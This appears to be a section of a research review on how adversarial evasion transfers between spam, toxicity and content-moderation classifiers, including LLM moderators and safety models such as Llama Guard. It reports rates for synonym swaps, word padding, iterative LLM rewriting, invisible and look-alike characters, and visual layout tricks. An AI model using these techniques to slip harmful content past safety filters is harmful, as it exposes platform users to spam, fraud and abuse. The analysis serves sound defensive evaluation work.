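Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured how differences between models affect transfer. This early work tested 63 models that sorted film reviews by sentiment and news stories by topic, not spam or abuse detectors. The researchers fooled one model, the surrogate, by replacing words with synonyms, then gave the successful texts to another. Their baseline was transfer between two copies of the same model trained from different random starting points. They then varied one feature of the surrogate at a time. The table shows how many percentage points transfer fell below the baseline with two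 attack methods, PWWS and GA.

| Feature that differed | News, PWWS | Reviews, PWWS | News, GA | Reviews, GA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Initial word representations | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Tokenisation mattered most in every column, but the size of its effect depended heavily on the attack. The experiment compared very different schemes, such as whole words and single characters. Most current language models use parts of words, so their tokenisers differ less from one another.

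The same study has evidence that shared training data helps evasion transfer between models. Yuan and colleagues used six models to compile a list of word replacements, then applied it without querying any target. Changing up to 30% of the words made the 63 models misclassify 69.0% of news stories and 87.7% of reviews on average. They compiled a second list without a model, using only how often each word appeared with each label in the training set, and it succeeded on 39.6% of news stories and 79.0% of reviews. Two synonyms can appear with different labels by chance, and every model trained on the same data can learn that difference. However, all the models in the study learned from the same training sets, and a spammer would rarely have a platform's data. Replacing so many words may also have changed the meaning of some texts.

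Spam filters may have similar blind spots. The seven freely available text-message models that Salman and colleagues tested caught messages with obvious signs of spam but struggled with subtler ones, especially promotions mixed with legitimate content. The researchers suggest that the models rely too much on easily recognised keywords, and that some learned from old collections of spam. The similar blind spots could therefore come from shared training data, a shared failure to understand the message, or both.

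Rewording gives the clearest evidence of a failure of understanding. Jian and colleagues took 1,000 rewrites developed against each of three moderators, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and tested them unchanged on the other two. Between 48.7% and 55.4% passed with their harmful intent still recognisable. The moderators had already missed 31.7% to 37.1% of the texts before rewording, so rewording explains only part of the pass rate.

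Jian and colleagues conclude that current language models do not reliably recover indirectly expressed meaning, even when people still understand it. This would explain why rewording that evades one company's model can also evade another's without a shared tokeniser or aligned gradients. The experiment shows that the rewrites transfer but doesn't isolate the cause. Large language models also learn from much of the same public text, which could lead them to miss the same things.

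### No detector has a single transfer rate

Transfer depends on both detectors, because the cosine is calculated from both their gradients, and on which detector is the surrogate. In the two-word example, suppose a message scores 2.0 above the (3, 4) filter's threshold and 1.0 above the (5, 0) filter's. A change developed on either filter lowers the other's score by 1.5. The change developed on the (3, 4) filter therefore evades both filters, but the change developed on the (5, 0) filter evades only that filter.

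Yuan and colleagues found the same asymmetry between real classifiers. On news stories, 35.7% of the texts that fooled BERT-type models also fooled LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, but only 19.0% of the texts that fooled LSTMs also fooled BERT-type models. The researchers observed that BERT-type models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few words affects them less.

The rate for a single target can therefore vary widely depending on the surrogate. In the digits experiment, the simple version of one linear classifier misclassified between 8% and 70% of the altered images, depending on which of ten surrogates produced them. The average over the ten was 40%.

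The most common measure of transfer is defined for a pair of models, a surrogate and a target. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, call it the fooling rate, which is the share of altered items fooling the surrogate that also fool the target. Like a raw evasion rate, it includes items that the target would have missed even if they had not been altered.

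Some studies divide the result by another success rate to make pairs easier to compare. Jian and colleagues divide success on the target by success on the surrogate, which gives 65.7% to 73.2% for their three moderators. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* divides by the success of an attack developed on the target itself. This ratio is closer to the cosine in the theory because it largely cancels out the target's own sensitivity. For a platform, though, low sensitivity is an advantage. A detector that passes 10% of transferred messages and 20% of those developed against it has the same ratio as one that passes 45% and 90%, but lets through far less spam.

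## Experiments on moderation models and abuse classifiers

Researchers first ran the same altered spam through more than one filter in the mid-2000s, and found that a change that defeats one filter can have no effect on another. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu added between 10 and 400 random words to one short spam message, making 1,000 versions at each length. They tested the versions on two free filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, both trained on the same 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate emails.

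SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. When 100 common English words were added to the message, SpamBayes classed 943 of the 1,000 versions as legitimate and 57 as unsure. CRM114 caught every version, however many words were added. Common words mostly raised its spam score, as the gradient theory predicts when the cosine between two detectors is negative. Wittel and Wu suggest that the added words happened to form sequences that CRM114 associated with spam.

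The test used only one message, and *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) notes a criticism that the emails had very little header information, which most filters of this kind rely on heavily. The result for SpamBayes held up when Meyer repeated the test for the filter's developers in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks* (2004). Of 1,000 versions with 100 common words added, 781 passed as legitimate. However, Meyer's unaltered message had a spam score of only 0.93 out of 1, so it was easier to disguise.

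SpamBayes's "unsure" class also makes the results harder to count. With 50 common words added, SpamBayes classified none of Wittel and Wu's versions as legitimate, but it classified 984 as "unsure". Virus Bulletin describes this as getting past SpamBayes, which is fair only if users read their unsure mail.

### The same words, two filters

A year later, Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, compared two filters trained on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labelled. The naive Bayes filter calculates each word's weight separately, from how often the word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The maximum-entropy filter sets all the weights together to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. Lowd and Meek set both filters to a 10% false positive rate, which they considered less excessive than it sounds because users had mislabelled some of the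 mail.

They then drew up lists of words typical of legitimate writing from four public collections of text, without using either filter, so both were held out. The table shows roughly how many words from each list a sender would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| Source of the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 133 | 305 |
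| Spoken English | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet discussions | 257 | 149 |

The best list against one filter was the worst against the other. A sender who didn't know which filter a recipient used would do best with the spoken-English list and would need about 256 words, compared with 112 or 149 for a sender who knew. The maximum-entropy filter was more accurate, missing 31% less unaltered spam, but it was harder to evade with only some of the lists.

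Word insertion can still affect newer models. In *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, Tang and Li (2025) used a word-count classifier as the surrogate to find words that help spam evade detection. They added these words to spam and tested the altered messages on filters built from GPT-2 and BERT. On one collection of emails, the filters missed 0.9% to 3.5% of the unaltered spam. They missed 27% to 38% of the spam when the words came after the first sentence, and all of it when the words came at the beginning.

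The 100% figure is probably weak evidence of transfer. Tang and Li's filters process only the first 32 tokens of each message, so words added at the front may have pushed the spam past that limit. Their results don't include a test with neutral text of the same length, which would have separated this effect from transfer. The surrogate and the targets were also trained on the same email collections, and the helpful words were limited to those that never appeared in the collections' spam. A sender outside the platform would rarely have such a list.

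### One email model that held out

Sabir, Babar and Gaire (2021) report in *ReinforceBug* that their altered texts fooled other models 46% of the time on average. They trained four neural networks of different designs for each of four tasks: detecting email spam, Twitter spam and toxic comments, and classifying the sentiment of reviews. For each task, they altered texts to fool the most accurate network, then tested the successful alterations on the other three. The alterations combined spelling changes with word substitutions but left web addresses unchanged, so that a spam message could still link to the sender's site.

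The 46% is the average of twelve results, which range from 16.3% to 72.2%. The averages for the tasks alone differ widely, at about 30% for email spam and 69% for toxic comments. Within email spam, the three held-out models differed almost threefold:

| Held-out email model | Accuracy on unaltered email | Evasion, ReinforceBug | Evasion, TextBugger | Evasion, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character-based network | 96.5% | 47.3% | 51.0% | 47.0% |
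| Word-based network | 97.5% | 27.5% | 17.3% | 12.5% |
| BiLSTM (reads text in both directions) | 97.6% | 16.3% | 16.5% | 12.3% |

Sabir and colleagues also ran two older attack methods, TextBugger and TextFooler, for comparison. The BiLSTM kept evasion below 17% against all three methods, while the character-based network let through about half of the messages each time. The resistance therefore seems to depend on the detector rather than on which attack was used. Accuracy on ordinary email was almost no help in predicting this difference, since the three models were within 1.1 percentage points of one another.

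These percentages cover only messages that had already evaded the surrogate, and ReinforceBug produced such messages for about a third of the emails. Out of 100 spam emails, about 16 would therefore evade both the surrogate and the character-based network, and about 5 would evade both the surrogate and the BiLSTM.

The toxic-comment results are harder to interpret because one held-out model had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments) of only 69%. It may have missed many of the toxic comments before anyone altered them, and the published transfer rates do not separate out these cases. The published Twitter example is a harmless tweet that was flagged as spam after it was altered, which is the opposite of evasion. The email results are the better guide for a spam filter.

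### Twelve rounds against a language model

EvoHarmBench, which Jian and colleagues released in August 2026, tests language models used as moderators. Its 5,002 Chinese posts come from shopping, social media and local-service platforms. They fall into five categories of about 1,000 posts each: pornographic content, abuse, spam and flooding, gambling and fraud, and advertising that diverts users to outside contacts. Two professional moderators labelled each post, and a third checked the labels.

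Jian and colleagues grouped the posts into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar intent and wording. For each cluster, a language model rewrote all the posts using one shared strategy. The moderator under test judged the rewrites, and a comparison model scored how recognisable the original harm remained. Over twelve rounds, the strategy changed in response to both results, and a change was kept only if it improved the score for the whole cluster. This favours evasion patterns that a sender could reuse, rather than wording that happens to work in a single post.

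DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp did the rewriting, comparing and revising against every moderator, so differences between moderators do not come from differences in the attacker. The harm in a rewrite counts as recognisable if it scores at least 0.5 out of 1. The success rate includes posts that the moderator would have missed even without rewriting.

The table gives the results for the seven leading models. All figures are percentages, and the category figures are for rewritten posts.

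| Moderator | Missed without rewriting | Evaded after rewriting | Pornographic | Abuse | Spam | Gambling and fraud | Diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7 | 73.1 | 78.9 | 46.8 | 65.8 | 97.7 | 82.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2 | 73.2 | 85.2 | 57.4 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 79.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1 | 73.0 | 94.3 | 48.3 | 72.4 | 71.2 | 81.6 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5 | 82.8 | 93.2 | 62.2 | 86.0 | 92.1 | 81.9 |
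| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6 | 85.4 | 94.8 | 73.1 | 81.8 | 97.6 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3 | 86.2 | 96.7 | 71.1 | 86.8 | 95.1 | 82.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3 | 88.8 | 98.5 | 78.6 | 91.6 | 90.5 | 87.2 |
| Average | 38.4 | 80.3 | 91.7 | 62.5 | 78.0 | 89.8 | 82.2 |

Before rewriting, the moderators missed 38.4% of the posts on average, a higher rate than for ordinary harmful posts because every post had already got past a real platform's moderation. After rewriting, the average rose to 80.3%. By the formula for the minimum conditional rate, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed at least 57% of the posts it had caught before rewriting, and GLM 5.1 missed at least 80%. Six smaller open-weight models, three of them fine-tuned on moderation data, missed an average of 91.2% of the rewritten posts.

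In one cluster of posts promoting gambling platforms, the seven moderation models caught every original but missed 85.7% of the rewrites on average. The average evasion rate exceeded 80% in 139 of the 229 clusters. Most of the increase in evasion came in the first few rounds, so a sender would not need many rounds.

GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all let through about 73% of the rewritten posts overall, but their results differ by category. On gambling and fraud, GPT-5.5 let through 97.7%, Claude 84.5% and Gemini 71.2%. The order reversed on pornographic content, where Gemini let through the most, at 94.3%. The overall figure is therefore a poor basis for a payment service or a dating app to choose between these models.

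### How far to trust the 80.3%

EvoHarmBench contains no legitimate posts, so it cannot measure false positives, and a moderator could score better by flagging more posts. The moderators' instructions also affect the rates. For advertising, the instructions were to let a post through if the evidence was insufficient. This leniency alone can't explain the rise from 38.4% to 80.3%, because the instructions were the same before and after rewriting, but stricter instructions might have lowered both figures. The posts are all in Chinese, whose writing system offers its own ways of disguising words, so the rates may not hold for other languages.

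The results seem repeatable. Jian and colleagues ran the whole process three times on 20 of the clusters with three of the smaller models, and the standard deviation between runs was below one percentage point for each model.

The automatic check of whether the harm remains recognisable is weaker. People reviewed a sample of rewrites and found the harm recognisable in 83.8% of those the comparison model had counted as successes and in 77% of those it had rejected. The check therefore barely separates rewrites that keep the harm recognisable from those that don't.

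Jian and colleagues call their success rates a lower bound because of those wrongly rejected rewrites. But the seven leading models already average 80.3%, so at most 19.7% of posts could have passed moderation and then failed the check. If the reviewers' judgments apply to these models, about 67% of all posts were correctly counted as successes, and wrongly rejected rewrites would add at most 15 points (77% of 19.7%). The true average would then be between about 67% and 82%, so the published figure is more likely to be slightly too high than too low.

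### From one moderator to another

The rewriting in the main test used the target's own answers, so the 80.3% does not measure transfer. The evidence on transfer comes from the test described earlier, in which three of the moderators received rewrites developed against one another. About half of the rewrites succeeded, which is a large share until one compares it with what each target missed without any rewriting:

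| Developed against | Tested on | Evaded | Target's misses without rewriting | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 36.2% | 14.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.4% | 37.1% | 18.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | 48.7% | 31.7% | 17.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.9% | 37.1% | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 31.7% | 21.1 |
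| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.5% | 36.2% | 16.3 |

Transferred rewriting raised the miss rate by roughly 14 to 21 percentage points. These differences are approximate because the miss rates without rewriting come from all 5,002 posts, while the transfer results come from samples of 1,000. Sampling alone could move each transfer result by about three points either way.

The ratio of success on the target to success on the source moderator, 66% to 73%, overstates transfer because both numbers include posts that the moderators would have missed anyway. Rewriting developed on GPT-5.5 itself raised its miss rate by 41.4 percentage points, while rewriting developed on the other two moderators raised it by 17.0 and 21.1 points, or 41% and 51% as much. Across all six pairs, rewriting developed on another company's model raised the target's miss rate by 38% to 51% as much as rewriting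 developed on the target itself.

The effect on posts that the target caught before they were rewritten is much less certain. For rewrites developed on GPT-5.5 and tested on Claude, the evasion rate on these posts could be from 22% to 79%, depending on how many of the passing rewrites came from posts that Claude had originally missed. Only results for individual posts would narrow the range. The attack's strength also depends heavily on which model does the rewriting.

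### Why a detector that catches little can look robust

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, found much lower transfer to Llama Guard 2, a safety model from Meta. Their surrogates were four smaller classifiers: BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, each trained once on Jigsaw, a collection of human-written comments, and once on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups. With full access to each surrogate, they replaced words in 7,400 texts and changed the surrogate's classification of 33% to 69% of them. They then tested these successfully altered texts on Llama Guard 2, counting a transfer when it classified the original correctly but the altered version incorrectly.

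| Surrogate | Transfer, all texts | Transfer, toxic texts only |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 3.1% | 26.3% |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 1.8% | 18.9% |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 14.6% | 42.2% |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 8.3% | 30.8% |

The transfer rates of 1.8% and 3.1% on Jigsaw, which Furniturewala and Zubiaga call negligible, do not show that Llama Guard 2 resists evasion, because about 92% of the Jigsaw texts in the test were harmless. Altering a harmless comment until a detector flags it produces a false positive, not an evasion, so including these comments makes the rates a poor measure of evasion.

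Llama Guard 2 also catches only about 6.5% of the toxic Jigsaw comments before any alteration, because its list of harms does not cover ordinary rudeness. This limits how many new misses alteration can cause. Of 1,000 toxic comments, it would catch 65. If 26.3% of those evade it after alteration, it newly misses 17 comments, or 1.7% of the total, and passes about 952 altogether. A hypothetical detector that catches 900 of the 1,000 and loses a tenth of them to alteration newly misses 90, or 9% of the total. That is about five times as many new misses, but it passes only 190 toxic comments altogether.

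The conditional rate avoids this illusion, and the toxic-only column appears to be such a rate, since a model that catches 6.5% of toxic comments cannot newly miss 26.3% of all of them. But the test set held only 583 toxic Jigsaw comments, and 6.5% of that is about 38, so the two Jigsaw rates are based on a few dozen comments at most. To judge a detector like this one, readers need the clean miss rate and the number of items the detector caught, as well as the evasion rate.

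ToxiGen is a better test because it contains hate speech against minority groups, which Llama Guard 2 is supposed to detect. Between 31% and 42% of its toxic texts transferred from surrogates that are far smaller than Llama Guard 2 and work differently.

Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attacked Llama Guard 2 directly, with full access to it, and succeeded on 80.5% of 2,000 ToxiGen texts. They contrast this with the low transfer rates and conclude that the weakness is specific to the model. But Llama Guard 2 classified only about 69% of ToxiGen texts correctly before alteration, so the 80.5% must include texts it already got wrong. The transfer rates exclude such texts, so the comparison exaggerates the gap between the two attacks.

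### Text arranged for the eye

Most moderation models process text as a sequence of tokens, while readers also notice how it looks on the page. In *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, Yang, Malloy and colleagues (2026) exploited this difference by placing short toxic statements inside harmless reviews and using formatting and layout to make the toxic words stand out to readers.

In two rounds of surveys with 370 participants, the researchers first compared 108 visual arrangements and picked the one in which readers most often recognised the toxic statement, 92% of the time. The main test then used that arrangement once per message. Because the researchers had chosen it for readability and made no trial attempts on the detectors, all ten detectors in this test were in effect held out, and no surrogate was used.

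The next table shows their results converted to miss rates. The ranges in the second and fourth columns span five categories of toxic text: hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults. The third column covers three older methods of changing spelling, words or characters, each tested on all the toxic text combined.

| Detector | Missed unaltered | Missed after older alterations | Missed after visual alteration |
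|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25–55% | 38% | 100% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 11–39% | 33–34% | 83–88% |
| Perspective API | 6–38% | 32–33% | 94–99% |
| Enkrypt AI | 3–35% | 25–27% | 100% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2–25% | 22–23% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0–25% | 19–22% | 99–100% |
| OpenAI omni-moderation | 3–22% | 19% | 97–100% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 3–22% | 17–18% | 95–100% |
| GPT-4o | 0–11% | 8–10% | 96–98% |
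| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0–8% | 5–8% | 88–93% |

Visual alteration got most of the toxic text past every detector. Azure's service and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite resisted it best, but they caught no more than 17% of the altered text in any category. If the texts before and after alteration are comparable, each detector missed at least 80% of what it had caught before in each category.

The older alterations appear to give a very different ranking, with evasion rates from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 38% for ShieldGemma 9B. Yang and colleagues also tried these methods on three more systems, and the highest rate among all thirteen was about 63%. These are raw rates, and for each of the ten detectors in the table, they fall within the range of its miss rates on unaltered text. The three methods also gave almost the same rate on each detector. Most likely, the older alterations had very little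 effect, and the column mostly shows how much toxic text each detector misses without them. A panel mean of these rates would therefore measure ordinary accuracy, even though it would look like a measure of evasion.

Part of the visual method's success comes from the harmless text around the toxic statement. Mixing toxic words into a review without visual cues got about 70% past Perspective API, and the best visual arrangement raised this to 99%. Mixing in harmless text resembles the padding that spammers used against word-count filters twenty years earlier. Without the visual cues, though, a reader might not pick the toxic words out of the review.

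Yang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for services that return a score, instead of setting every detector to the same false positive rate, so small differences between detectors in the table mean little. They also tried up to three arrangements of each message, stopping when one passed, which raised the evasion rate to as much as 100%. An attacker needs to see the target's verdicts to do this, so the higher rate does not measure transfer.

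The 92% recognition rate applies to attentive readers, because participants were told that they might see harmful language and asked to look for it. Someone scrolling through reviews on a phone would probably notice less. Participants weren't simply guessing, since they reported harmful content only about 3% of the time in separate surveys that contained only harmless text. An insult does its harm once the target recognises it, but a scam also has to persuade the reader to act, and the surveys did not test whether a message hidden in a hotel review could do that.

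## How an average hides failure in a few detectors

A panel's mean miss rate of 30% can come from seven detectors that each miss about 30% of altered spam, or from one detector that misses most of it and several that miss very little. A platform would need to respond differently in each case, but many published evaluations don't let readers tell which case they are seeing. Suya and colleagues found that researchers testing attacks on image classifiers typically report the overall success rate and the number of queries used, but ignore how success varies across examples and tasks.

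The text-message study by Salman and colleagues is more informative because it reports results for seven spam models separately and for the seven voting together. The researchers downloaded 33 models from Hugging Face, a public collection of AI models. Only 11 ran, and the robustness tests cover the 7 whose accuracy was above 80%. The researchers altered a random sample of spam in eight ways that a sender could deliver by text message. Six made small visible changes to common spam keywords, and the other two used invisible characters and look-alike characters. The study also covers phone apps and models that the researchers trained themselves.

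### Similar averages, different failures

Salman and colleagues published the share of altered spam that each model caught. The next table converts those shares into raw evasion rates and summarises them across the seven models. The study does not report the means, which are calculated here from its tables.

| Alteration | Lowest rate of any model | Panel mean | Worst-detector rate | All-evaded share |
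|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted letters | 4.6% | 13.7% | 29.1% | 0.5% |
| Inserted letters | 11.0% | 25.8% | 43.4% | 2.0% |
| Word substitution | 14.8% | 29.0% | 48.0% | 2.3% |
| Swapped letters | 19.6% | 29.7% | 44.1% | 3.3% |
| Invisible characters | 8.7% | 30.1% | 82.4% | 0.3% |
| Visible symbols in place of letters | 12.8% | 31.0% | 41.1% | 4.8% |
| Spaces inside words | 18.9% | 38.6% | 49.0% | 5.1% |
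| Look-alike characters | 29.1% | 59.3% | 82.4% | 16.6% |

Invisible characters got 82% of the spam past the worst model, while word substitution, swapped letters and visible symbols got at most 48% past any model. This difference doesn't show in the means, which are between 29% and 31% for all four alterations. Only one message altered with invisible characters got past all seven models, the smallest all-evaded share in the table.

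The separate results for the two character alterations explain the difference. The model names are the study's own labels.

| Model | Missed unaltered | Missed with invisible characters | Missed with look-alike characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| maria_distilbert | 2.3% | 8.7% | 68.1% |
| maria_roberta | 0.3% | 82.4% | 82.4% |
| mrm8488_bert | 21.7% | 44.4% | 29.1% |
| ngadou_bert | 5.9% | 9.4% | 32.1% |
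| satish860_sms | 3.6% | 11.7% | 64.0% |
| sureshs_distilbert | 7.1% | 19.4% | 72.4% |
| wesley_bert | 14.8% | 34.4% | 66.8% |
| Panel mean | 8.0% | 30.1% | 59.3% |

With invisible characters, only wesley_bert has a failure rate within ten points of the mean. Two of the seven models, maria_roberta and mrm8488_bert, account for 60% of the sum of the rates, whereas any two would account for 29% if all seven failed equally. Much of mrm8488_bert's share is not due to the alteration, because this model misses 21.7% of the spam even when it is unaltered. Maria_roberta alone accounts for more than half of the panel's increase in failure over unaltered spam, and without that model the mean would be 21.3%.

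Failure on messages with look-alike characters is much more widespread. Five of the seven models miss at least 64% of these messages, and the two highest miss rates make up only 37% of the sum of all seven. Removing any one model would leave the mean between 55% and 64%, so the mean of 59.3% is a reasonable summary of the panel.

The models' ranking also changes between attacks. With invisible characters, mrm8488_bert is the second-worst model, but with look-alike characters it is the best. RoBERTa models divide text differently from BERT models, which may be why invisible characters affect maria_roberta so much, but Salman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

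The models' false positive rates range from 0.22% to 13.02%. The highest rate is ngadou_bert's, so its miss rates under both character alterations may be fairly low partly because it tends to flag messages of all kinds.

### Whether the same messages pass every model

Even a full table of separate rates doesn't show whether the detectors miss the same messages. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three companies hiring from ten strong candidates. If all three companies wrongly reject the same two people, those two get no job. If each company wrongly rejects a separate pair, every candidate still has a chance somewhere. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases.

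Separate rates do set limits on the answer:

- All-evaded share ≤ the lowest evasion rate of any detector
- Share evading at least one detector ≥ the highest evasion rate of any detector

The share of messages that evade every detector can't exceed the strictest detector's evasion rate, because each of those messages must also evade the strictest detector. The share that evade at least one detector can't be lower than the weakest detector's evasion rate, because it includes every message that evades the weakest. Both limits hold however the detectors' mistakes overlap.

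The all-evaded share also has a floor, which is the sum of the rates minus (*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of detectors, or zero if that result is negative. If seven detectors each miss 90% of the messages, at least 30% of the messages must evade all seven. The floor is zero unless the rates are very high, and it is zero for both character alterations. Given only the separate rates, the all-evaded share for look-alike characters could be anywhere from 0% to 29.1%.

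Salman and colleagues tested three voting rules, which flag a message when any of the seven models flags it, when more than half do, or when all do. A message that escapes the any-model rule has evaded all seven models, and one that escapes the all-model rule has evaded at least one. The next table compares the results with the shares one would expect if the models' misses were independent. Under independence, the share of messages that evade all seven models would be the product of the seven separate miss rates.

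| Models evaded | Invisible, observed | Invisible, if independent | Look-alike, observed | Look-alike, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 94.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% | 99.9% |
| At least four | 26.3% | 8.6% | 75.3% | 71.3% |
| All seven | 0.3% | 0.002% | 16.6% | 1.6% |

When messages are altered with look-alike characters, 16.6% evade all seven models, ten times the share expected if the models failed independently. All seven models catch 7.9% of the altered messages, compared with about 0.1% expected under independence. So the models tend to succeed and fail together. No unaltered message in the sample evaded all seven models, so the alteration accounts for the whole 16.6%.

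Invisible characters are a bigger problem than the share of messages that evade every model suggests. About a quarter of the messages evade at least four models, three times the share expected if the models failed independently. Although maria_roberta accounts for much of the mean, some messages also evade several of the stronger models.

Toups and colleagues found the same pattern in commercial services that classify text, speech and faces. They compared three services on each of eleven collections of unaltered items. In every collection, all three were wrong on the same item more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the services' error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. With independent errors, all three would have been wrong on 2.7% of the recordings, but they were all wrong on 12.9%.

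Spam models may fail on the same messages because those messages are difficult. Some spam has few obvious signs that it is spam, and an alteration may change one message more than another. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this explanation with nine language models that judged whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Difficulty, measured by how much 100 people disagreed about each item, explained only 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges. The models therefore seem to share blind spots that people don't have. Telling whether the spam models do too would require similar human judgments of the altered text messages.

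The panel mean can fall even when the shared failures remain. Toups and colleagues studied cases in which one commercial service improved from one year to the next. Both other services had also failed on 27% of the items it previously got wrong, but on only 10% of the items it corrected. In one case, Amazon's service corrected 303 mistakes, none of them on items that both competitors had got wrong. If spam detectors improve in the same way, updating one will lower the panel mean, but most of the messages that pass every detector will continue to do so.

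### Problems in the text-message data

It is unclear whether any of the seven models was used to create the alterations. If one was, its evasion rate would not measure transfer. Salman and colleagues describe an attacker who can submit messages and see a model's answers, but they name no model used this way. For invisible and look-alike characters, they used published code from Boucher and colleagues. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which applied the same method to fact-checking systems, describes a search that repeatedly queries a model to find the changes that most reduce its score for the correct answer.

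The researchers seem to have reused one set of altered messages for different models, since they later tested a retrained model on examples "previously generated from the holdout set". If so, probably at most a few of the seven models guided the changes. With invisible characters, the mean for the other six models would be 21.3% if maria_roberta alone guided the changes, and 33.6% if maria_distilbert alone did. For look-alike characters, leaving out any one model moves the mean by no more than about five points, so the conclusion that they affect most of the panel does not depend on which model guided the changes.

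The results for maria_roberta also conflict. According to the robustness table, it caught 99.7% of the unaltered sample, but elsewhere in the study it caught only 68.2% of 5,000 spam messages. The 99.7% figure matches the share of legitimate messages it correctly passed, so the researchers may have copied the wrong number. However, the votes show that all seven models flagged the same 78.4% of the unaltered sample, which would be impossible if maria_roberta had caught only 68.2% of it.

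The other six models also caught a larger share of the sample than of the 5,000 messages, by 4 to 20 percentage points. A random sample of this size would rarely differ by more than about five points. The sample may therefore contain spam that is unusually easy to catch, in which case the same alterations could get an even larger share of ordinary spam past the models.

The conflict affects the conditional evasion rate more than the raw rate. With invisible characters, maria_roberta's minimum conditional rate is 82% if it caught 99.7% of the unaltered messages and 74% if it caught 68.2%, so it fails badly in both cases.

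The reported number of messages is also inconsistent with the published rates. Salman and colleagues give the sample size as 300, but with 300 messages every percentage rounded to one decimal place must end in .0, .3 or .7. Many of the rates do not, including 17.6% and 83.4%. The published rates do fit a sample of 392, where 17.6% is 69 messages and 83.4% is 327. If the sample was 392, 65 messages with look-alike characters evaded all seven models. The percentages could still be correct if the stated sample size is wrong, but readers can't tell which messages the researchers tested.

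### Seven detectors as a sample of all detectors

A platform that uses none of the seven models may still want to know how a typical spam detector would do. For this purpose the panel is a sample of detectors, just as the messages are a sample of spam, and both samples add uncertainty. If the detectors are independent draws from some larger population, the variance of the panel mean is roughly

*V*(detectors) ÷ *k* + *V*(messages) ÷ *n* + *V*(remainder) ÷ (*k* × *n*)

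Here *k* is the number of detectors and *n* is the number of messages. *V*(detectors) measures how much evasion rates differ between detectors, and *V*(messages) measures how much messages differ in how easily they get past detectors. The remainder covers differences specific to a particular pairing of detector and message. Adding messages shrinks the second and third terms but not the first.

With invisible characters, the seven rates have a standard deviation of 26.8 points. Dividing by √7 gives a standard error of 10.1 points, and multiplying that by 2.45, the usual factor for a sample of seven, gives a 95% interval of about 30 ± 25 points, so the average evasion rate over all detectors of this kind could be anywhere from about 5% to 55%. Testing a million messages would not make the interval noticeably narrower. Narrowing it to ±5 points would take about 110 detectors if they varied as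 much as these seven. For look-alike characters, the interval is 59 ± 19 points.

These intervals are only a rough guide because the formula assumes random sampling and roughly bell-shaped variation. One of the seven rates is far above the rest, and the panel consists of whichever public models ran and passed the accuracy cut-off. Commercial detectors may be very different.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit in tests of AI agents. An agent's score depends on both its language model and its scaffold, the software that connects the model to tools. Nine of the benchmarks analysed had results for only two or three scaffolds each. Across the study's evaluations, adding an unlimited number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, because most of the uncertainty came from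 having so few scaffolds.

Reliability also depended on what was being ranked. It ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for particular model-and-scaffold pairs, and from 0.148 to 0.841 for the underlying models. A similar distinction applies to spam detectors. If a company uses exactly the seven detectors in a panel, the choice of detectors adds no sampling error. Its uncertainty about the mean comes mainly from the messages, and with 392 of them it is at most about 5 points either way. The ±25 points apply to conclusions about other detectors.

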